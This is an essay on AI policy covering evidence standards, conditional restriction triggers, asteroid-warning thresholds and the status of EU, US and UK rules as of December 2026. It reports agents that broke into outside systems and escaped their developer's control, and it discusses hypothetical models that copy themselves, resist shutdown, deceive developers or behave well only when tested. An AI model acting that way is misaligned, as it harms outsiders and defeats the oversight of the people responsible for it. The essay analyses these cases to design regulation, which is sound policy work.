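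"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" proposes 15 goals, all of which concern process. Governments would set up AI institutes and require developers to register their most powerful models, describe them, and report the computing power they used. Developers would assess the risks, have outsiders do the same, plan how to reduce them, monitor models after release, and document their security measures and shutdown procedures. The public would see an edited version of these documents, and courts could compare one developer's with another's. The remaining goals are labels on AI-made content, protection for whistleblowers, and incident reports. According to the paper, as of February 2025 the European Union fully met nine of the 15 goals, while Britain and the United States each fully met one, by having an institute.

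Some people want governments to compel companies to look for AI dangers, because companies have a reason not to. Lawyers advise firms against writing down dangers, since an engineer's worried email can lose the firm a lawsuit years later. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect support. It examined 2,664 public comments on 40 American government consultations about AI and found that businesses supplied less evidence than universities, civil society groups and government bodies in comments of the same length. The paper takes this as a sign that industry doesn't capture regulators through public comments alone. The finding also suggests that regulators who want the companies' evidence will have to require it.

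In the best-known part of their argument, Casper and colleagues print three quotations with the subject removed and ask which is about tobacco, which is about climate change and which is about AI. The quotations come from a cancer doctor who testified in 1965, the climate sceptic Fred Singer, writing in 1990, and members of Congress who opposed SB 1047.

Climate change is a closer match than tobacco for a threat with no incident record, because most of the damage from climate change was still a forecast in 1990. The US Surgeon General had linked smoking to lung cancer by 1965, so the tobacco industry was denying evidence that already existed.

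Casper and colleagues answer two objections to their goals. The first is that the goals would be burdensome. They reply that the leading developers have already promised to do some of the most demanding parts. The second is that reports would lead to heavier rules later. They reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded lawmakers, and that a democracy shouldn't be protected from information. Both replies seem right to me, though incomplete.

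But Casper and colleagues don't say what finding would justify a restriction, so a developer could meet all 15 goals for a decade without facing one.

### Counting prediction as evidence

After his veto, Newsom asked three scholars to lead an expert group, and Bommasani and colleagues published its report in June 2025. They took no position on any bill. They argued that policymakers can insist on randomised trials in medicine because the science is mature, but that the science of testing AI is not, so they should also use simulations, adversarial tests, historical comparisons and forecasts. Citing the history of the internet, they added that early choices are hard to reverse, which makes delay more harmful than it looks. Senator Scott Wiener then rewrote SB 53 to follow many of their recommendations.

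Governments can treat predictions as evidence without accepting every confident story, because some predictions deserve more trust than others. In 2023, the researchers Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes showed that most of the global warming projections Exxon's scientists had made since 1977 proved accurate. A government that had acted on those projections would have had good evidence for doing so, years before most of the damage occurred.

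Nobody has a track record of forecasting AI catastrophes, and forecasts of AI's abilities are much easier to check than forecasts of disaster. Governments can therefore reasonably use capability forecasts to justify quite demanding tests, but they should want more than a forecast of disaster before stopping anyone's work.

### Building resilience instead

Bommasani has since written with two well-known critics of AI alarm. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI will transform society, but they expect the pace to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in AI. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, a government can't rely on keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands. The paper calls for a broad range of defences centred on resilience, the most neglected part.

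Kapoor and Narayanan set out the case against restrictions in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They argue that non-proliferation is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads defences across society. According to Stephen Downes, a writer on learning technology who disagrees with them, they call an intervention extraordinary if it restricts activity because of anticipated harm, limits people who aren't directly responsible, or bypasses normal government. The first criterion would make every pre-emptive restriction extraordinary.

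*AI as Normal Technology*, the 2025 essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor first set out this view, has drawn much criticism. *AI is Not Normal Technology* attributes the essay's popularity to people wanting it to be true, which may be so but doesn't show that it's wrong. A better objection is that slow institutions delay only the changes that people choose. A hospital may take years to buy an AI system, but its slow purchasing wouldn't delay an agent that breaks into its servers.

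Resilience also helps only if it is already in place. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that governments have been reluctant to pay for it, partly because rules for a few AI companies are easier to justify than rules for everyone else. According to *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), AI is spreading through American power, water and transport systems faster than anyone can safeguard them. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments that don't invest in resilience now will end up taking extraordinary measures anyway, which will be more onerous and less effective.

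Kapoor and colleagues expect gradual change, but AI that improved itself would undermine that expectation, so they plan to test regularly whether AI agents can carry out open-ended research. In the first round, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that the agents wrote. If reviewers began to accept such papers, a government could treat that as a trigger for restricting AI.

### Conditional commitments

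A conditional commitment, often called an if-then commitment, sets out in advance what measure will follow a particular finding. It needs a precisely defined finding, an independent party to check for it, a measure that follows automatically, and a condition for lifting the measure.

A commitment to restrict AI only if a specified finding occurs can appeal to people who disagree about the risk, because they expect different costs. Suppose the restriction would cost $100 billion. For a sceptic who sees a 1% chance of the finding, the expected cost is $1 billion. For someone who sees a 50% chance, it is $50 billion, which they think is worth paying for the protection. The sceptic should worry mainly about a false alarm, so both sides have good reason to debate the test instead of the probability of catastrophe.

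Suppose a government will restrict a model if, in at least three of ten attempts in a sealed test, it copies itself to another computer and keeps running after its operators try to stop it. A model that can do this half the time will set off the trigger in about 95% of tests. A model that can do it one time in ten will set it off in only 7% of tests, though it is hardly safe. Lowering the threshold to one success in ten raises the 7% to 65%, but a model that succeeds one time in a hundred will then also set off the trigger in about 10% of tests. Running more attempts reduces both the chance of missing a dangerous model and the chance of a false alarm.

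If restrictions apply only after danger is proven, developers benefit from testing badly. Anthropic used a different trigger in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than its earlier models had. The company had not established that the model could seriously help someone make biological weapons, but it could no longer clearly rule that out.

Companies can rewrite their own promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. OpenAI's framework now lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind, arguing that stopping alone would let less careful rivals take the lead. That reasoning is sound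 for a single company, and it is the best argument for putting triggers into law.

Governments also need to be able to carry out a restriction. *Radical Optionality* argues for building that capacity now, on the assumption that AI could transform the world within ten years in ways nobody can predict. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* similarly proposes that the United States prepare to slow work on AI that automates AI research, targeting only activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm. Its proponents admit they aren't certain that slowing this work would do more good than harm. Preparing costs fairly little, but an agency with the power to slow research may look for reasons to use it.

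### How asteroid warnings work

Astronomers have had working triggers for years. After an asteroid exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013, two international groups formed with the backing of the United Nations, one to issue warnings and one to plan space missions. They agreed on these thresholds:

| Finding | What follows |
|---|---|
| Over 1% chance of impact, object wider than about 10 metres | The International Asteroid Warning Network alerts governments |
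| Over 1% chance within 50 years, wider than about 50 metres | Space agencies begin planning a mission to deflect it |
| Over 10% chance within 20 years, wider than about 20 metres | Governments begin preparing on the ground |

In December 2024 a telescope in Chile found 2024 YR4, an asteroid 40 to 90 metres wide that might hit Earth on 22 December 2032. By late January 2025 the estimated chance of impact had passed 1%, and the International Asteroid Warning Network issued an alert. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group met in early February and decided to wait for better observations. The estimate peaked at 3.1% on 18 February and fell to almost zero within a week. It never reached 10%, the threshold for planning evacuations.

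Estimates of the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth often rise before they fall. Each new observation shrinks the stretch of space where the asteroid might be when it crosses the Earth's path. The estimate rises while the Earth is still inside that stretch and drops to nearly zero once the Earth falls outside it. If every point in the stretch were equally likely, a 1% chance would mean a stretch about 1.3 million kilometres long, or 100 times the Earth's width, and a 3.1% chance would mean about 410,000 kilometres.

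A low threshold produces a predictable share of false alarms. If the estimates are sound, at most one in ten warnings that start at 1% will ever reach 10%. If more did, and a tenth of those ended in an impact, the original chance would have been higher than 1%. A rise from 1% to 3.1%, like that of the asteroid 2024 YR4, can happen to nearly one warning in three. The 2024 YR4 alert was therefore not a mistake, and officials could know beforehand that most such alerts would end with an Earth impact ruled out.

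AI has no theory comparable to orbital mechanics, as Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out, so nobody can calculate the probability of a disaster from a test result. Astronomers also knew the exact date of the possible asteroid impact, so they knew how long they could safely keep observing.

Evidence about AI threats is harder to check independently than evidence about asteroids. Anyone with a good enough telescope could observe the asteroid 2024 YR4, and separate teams in the United States and Europe calculated the odds that it would hit Earth, whereas AI developers hold most of the evidence about their own models. Observing an asteroid doesn't change its course, but a model may behave better in a test, and a developer may stop just short of a threshold that would trigger restrictions. Test results for an AI model also go out of date when the next model appears, while observations of an asteroid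 stay useful for years.

Governments could still copy the order of the thresholds, issuing an alert when evidence is weak, planning when it is stronger, and leaving very expensive measures until later. For AI, events or test results would have to trigger each step, because nobody can calculate the probabilities.

### What sets off the existing rules

| What sets it off | Rule | What follows | Status in early December 2026 |
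|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | EU AI Act, above 10²⁵ operations | The developer must test the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents | In force, and enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Training computation and company revenue | California's SB 53, above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million a year | The developer must publish a safety framework and follow it | In force since January 2026 |
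| Much the same | New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits in Illinois | Both start in January 2027, and the audits in 2028 |
| A reported incident | SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act | A report within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York | As above |
| A finding of systemic risk | EU AI Act | The Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn | Available since August 2026 |
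| A near miss | Britain's plans | Reports to the government | Not yet in force |

No law in the table sets a test result that would stop a model's release. SB 53 comes closest, because it makes large developers set their own capability thresholds and fines them up to $1 million for breaking their own framework. This lets the state enforce a company's promises, but it also gives the company a reason to promise little. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as SB 1047 would have, but the final version dropped that ban.

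Thresholds based on computation or revenue measure how big a developer is, but indicate little about how dangerous its model is. Casper and colleagues defend such thresholds for process rules because the worst outcome is some unnecessary paperwork. Bommasani and colleagues want lawmakers to be able to change the numbers, and to replace the measure if a better one appears.

The incident triggers have a different weakness. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, so the break-ins of 2026 wouldn't qualify on that ground. They might qualify under another heading, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but the developer is the first to judge whether they do.

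The EU's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic will show how far its law reaches. In October, the European Commission asked both companies for details of the break-ins, including whether any organisations in the EU were affected. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December and could open formal investigations that month or in January. A company that broke the rules could be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales.

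*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers the incidents involving OpenAI's agents. The Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. The people who spoke to Bloomberg about the inquiries thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The agents came from models OpenAI never meant to release, and they showed that a model can hurt outsiders before anyone sells it, which weakens the case for the exemption.

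Britain has no law on frontier AI safety. In October the Cabinet Office said it would look at how to identify and report near misses, working out the details with Parliament, technical experts and the operators of essential services. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that a week later the government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on AI-related incidents, with detailed rules and a consultation with industry to follow. The Commons considered the Lords' changes to the bill on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), and the bill was still going through Parliament at the end of that month.

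Critics disagree about how far the plan should go. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that the new clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reports that peers had asked in September for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems. The Commons committee listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, the first being that they don't define acceptable harm or risk thresholds. It also noted that the AI Security Institute relies on voluntary cooperation, which doesn't guarantee that a company will disclose an incident.

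Officials can't act on a trigger if nobody tells them it has been met, and late disclosure has already been a problem in Australia. OpenAI's agents recently caused a breach of healthcare systems there, and the prime minister complained that the company took far too long to reveal it. *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the minister, Kanishka Narayan, called a similar major cyberattack on Britain "likely, if not inevitable".

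### Matching measures to evidence

The last two columns of this table are judgements based on the two sides' published arguments, because no one has surveyed them on what evidence they would accept for each measure.

| Measure | Cost | Reversibility | Weakest evidence supporters would accept | Weakest evidence critics would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and near misses | Low, mostly staff time and legal exposure | Easy | A plausible mechanism | Near misses that have already happened |
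| Independent testing before release | Moderate, with some delay to each release | Fairly easy | Forecasts that dangerous abilities are close | Tests showing that models add to what attackers can already do |
| Licensing of developers | High, especially for small firms | Hard, because licensed firms gain from keeping rivals out | Dangerous abilities in tests, and near misses that developers failed to prevent | Serious harm that existing law failed to prevent |
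| A temporary pause | Very high, perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars a year | Easy on paper, harder if rivals use the time to catch up | Theory, and the lack of any proven way to control the next models | An agent that survives outside its developer's control and resists shutdown |
| An indefinite ban | Highest, and it grows each year | Hard, because researchers disperse and agencies settle in | Theory that nobody could control a superintelligence | A catastrophe, or proof that no lesser measure could prevent one |

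Supporters of a pause or a ban would act on weaker evidence than supporters of licensing, although a pause or a ban would cost far more. This is consistent if they believe that the harm would be human extinction and that only stopping AI development would prevent it. People who doubt either belief will find it unreasonable to impose a pause or a ban on such weak evidence, and better evidence about current models won't change their minds.

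Reporting is the easiest measure to agree on, because the near misses that critics would want as evidence have already happened. Agreement on testing is also achievable, at least for hacking, where test results and real break-ins support the same conclusion.

A trigger for pausing AI development is hard to set. If an agent first survives a shutdown on the real internet, that evidence may persuade critics too late for a pause to help. The same result in a sealed test would come in time, and both sides could agree beforehand on the number of attempts and the independent testers. Critics would have to accept a laboratory result as real evidence, and supporters would have to let development continue until the result came. A model might behave well because it recognised the test, so the trigger should also count what agents do during ordinary work inside the company. Governments would learn about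 that behaviour only if companies had a duty to report it.
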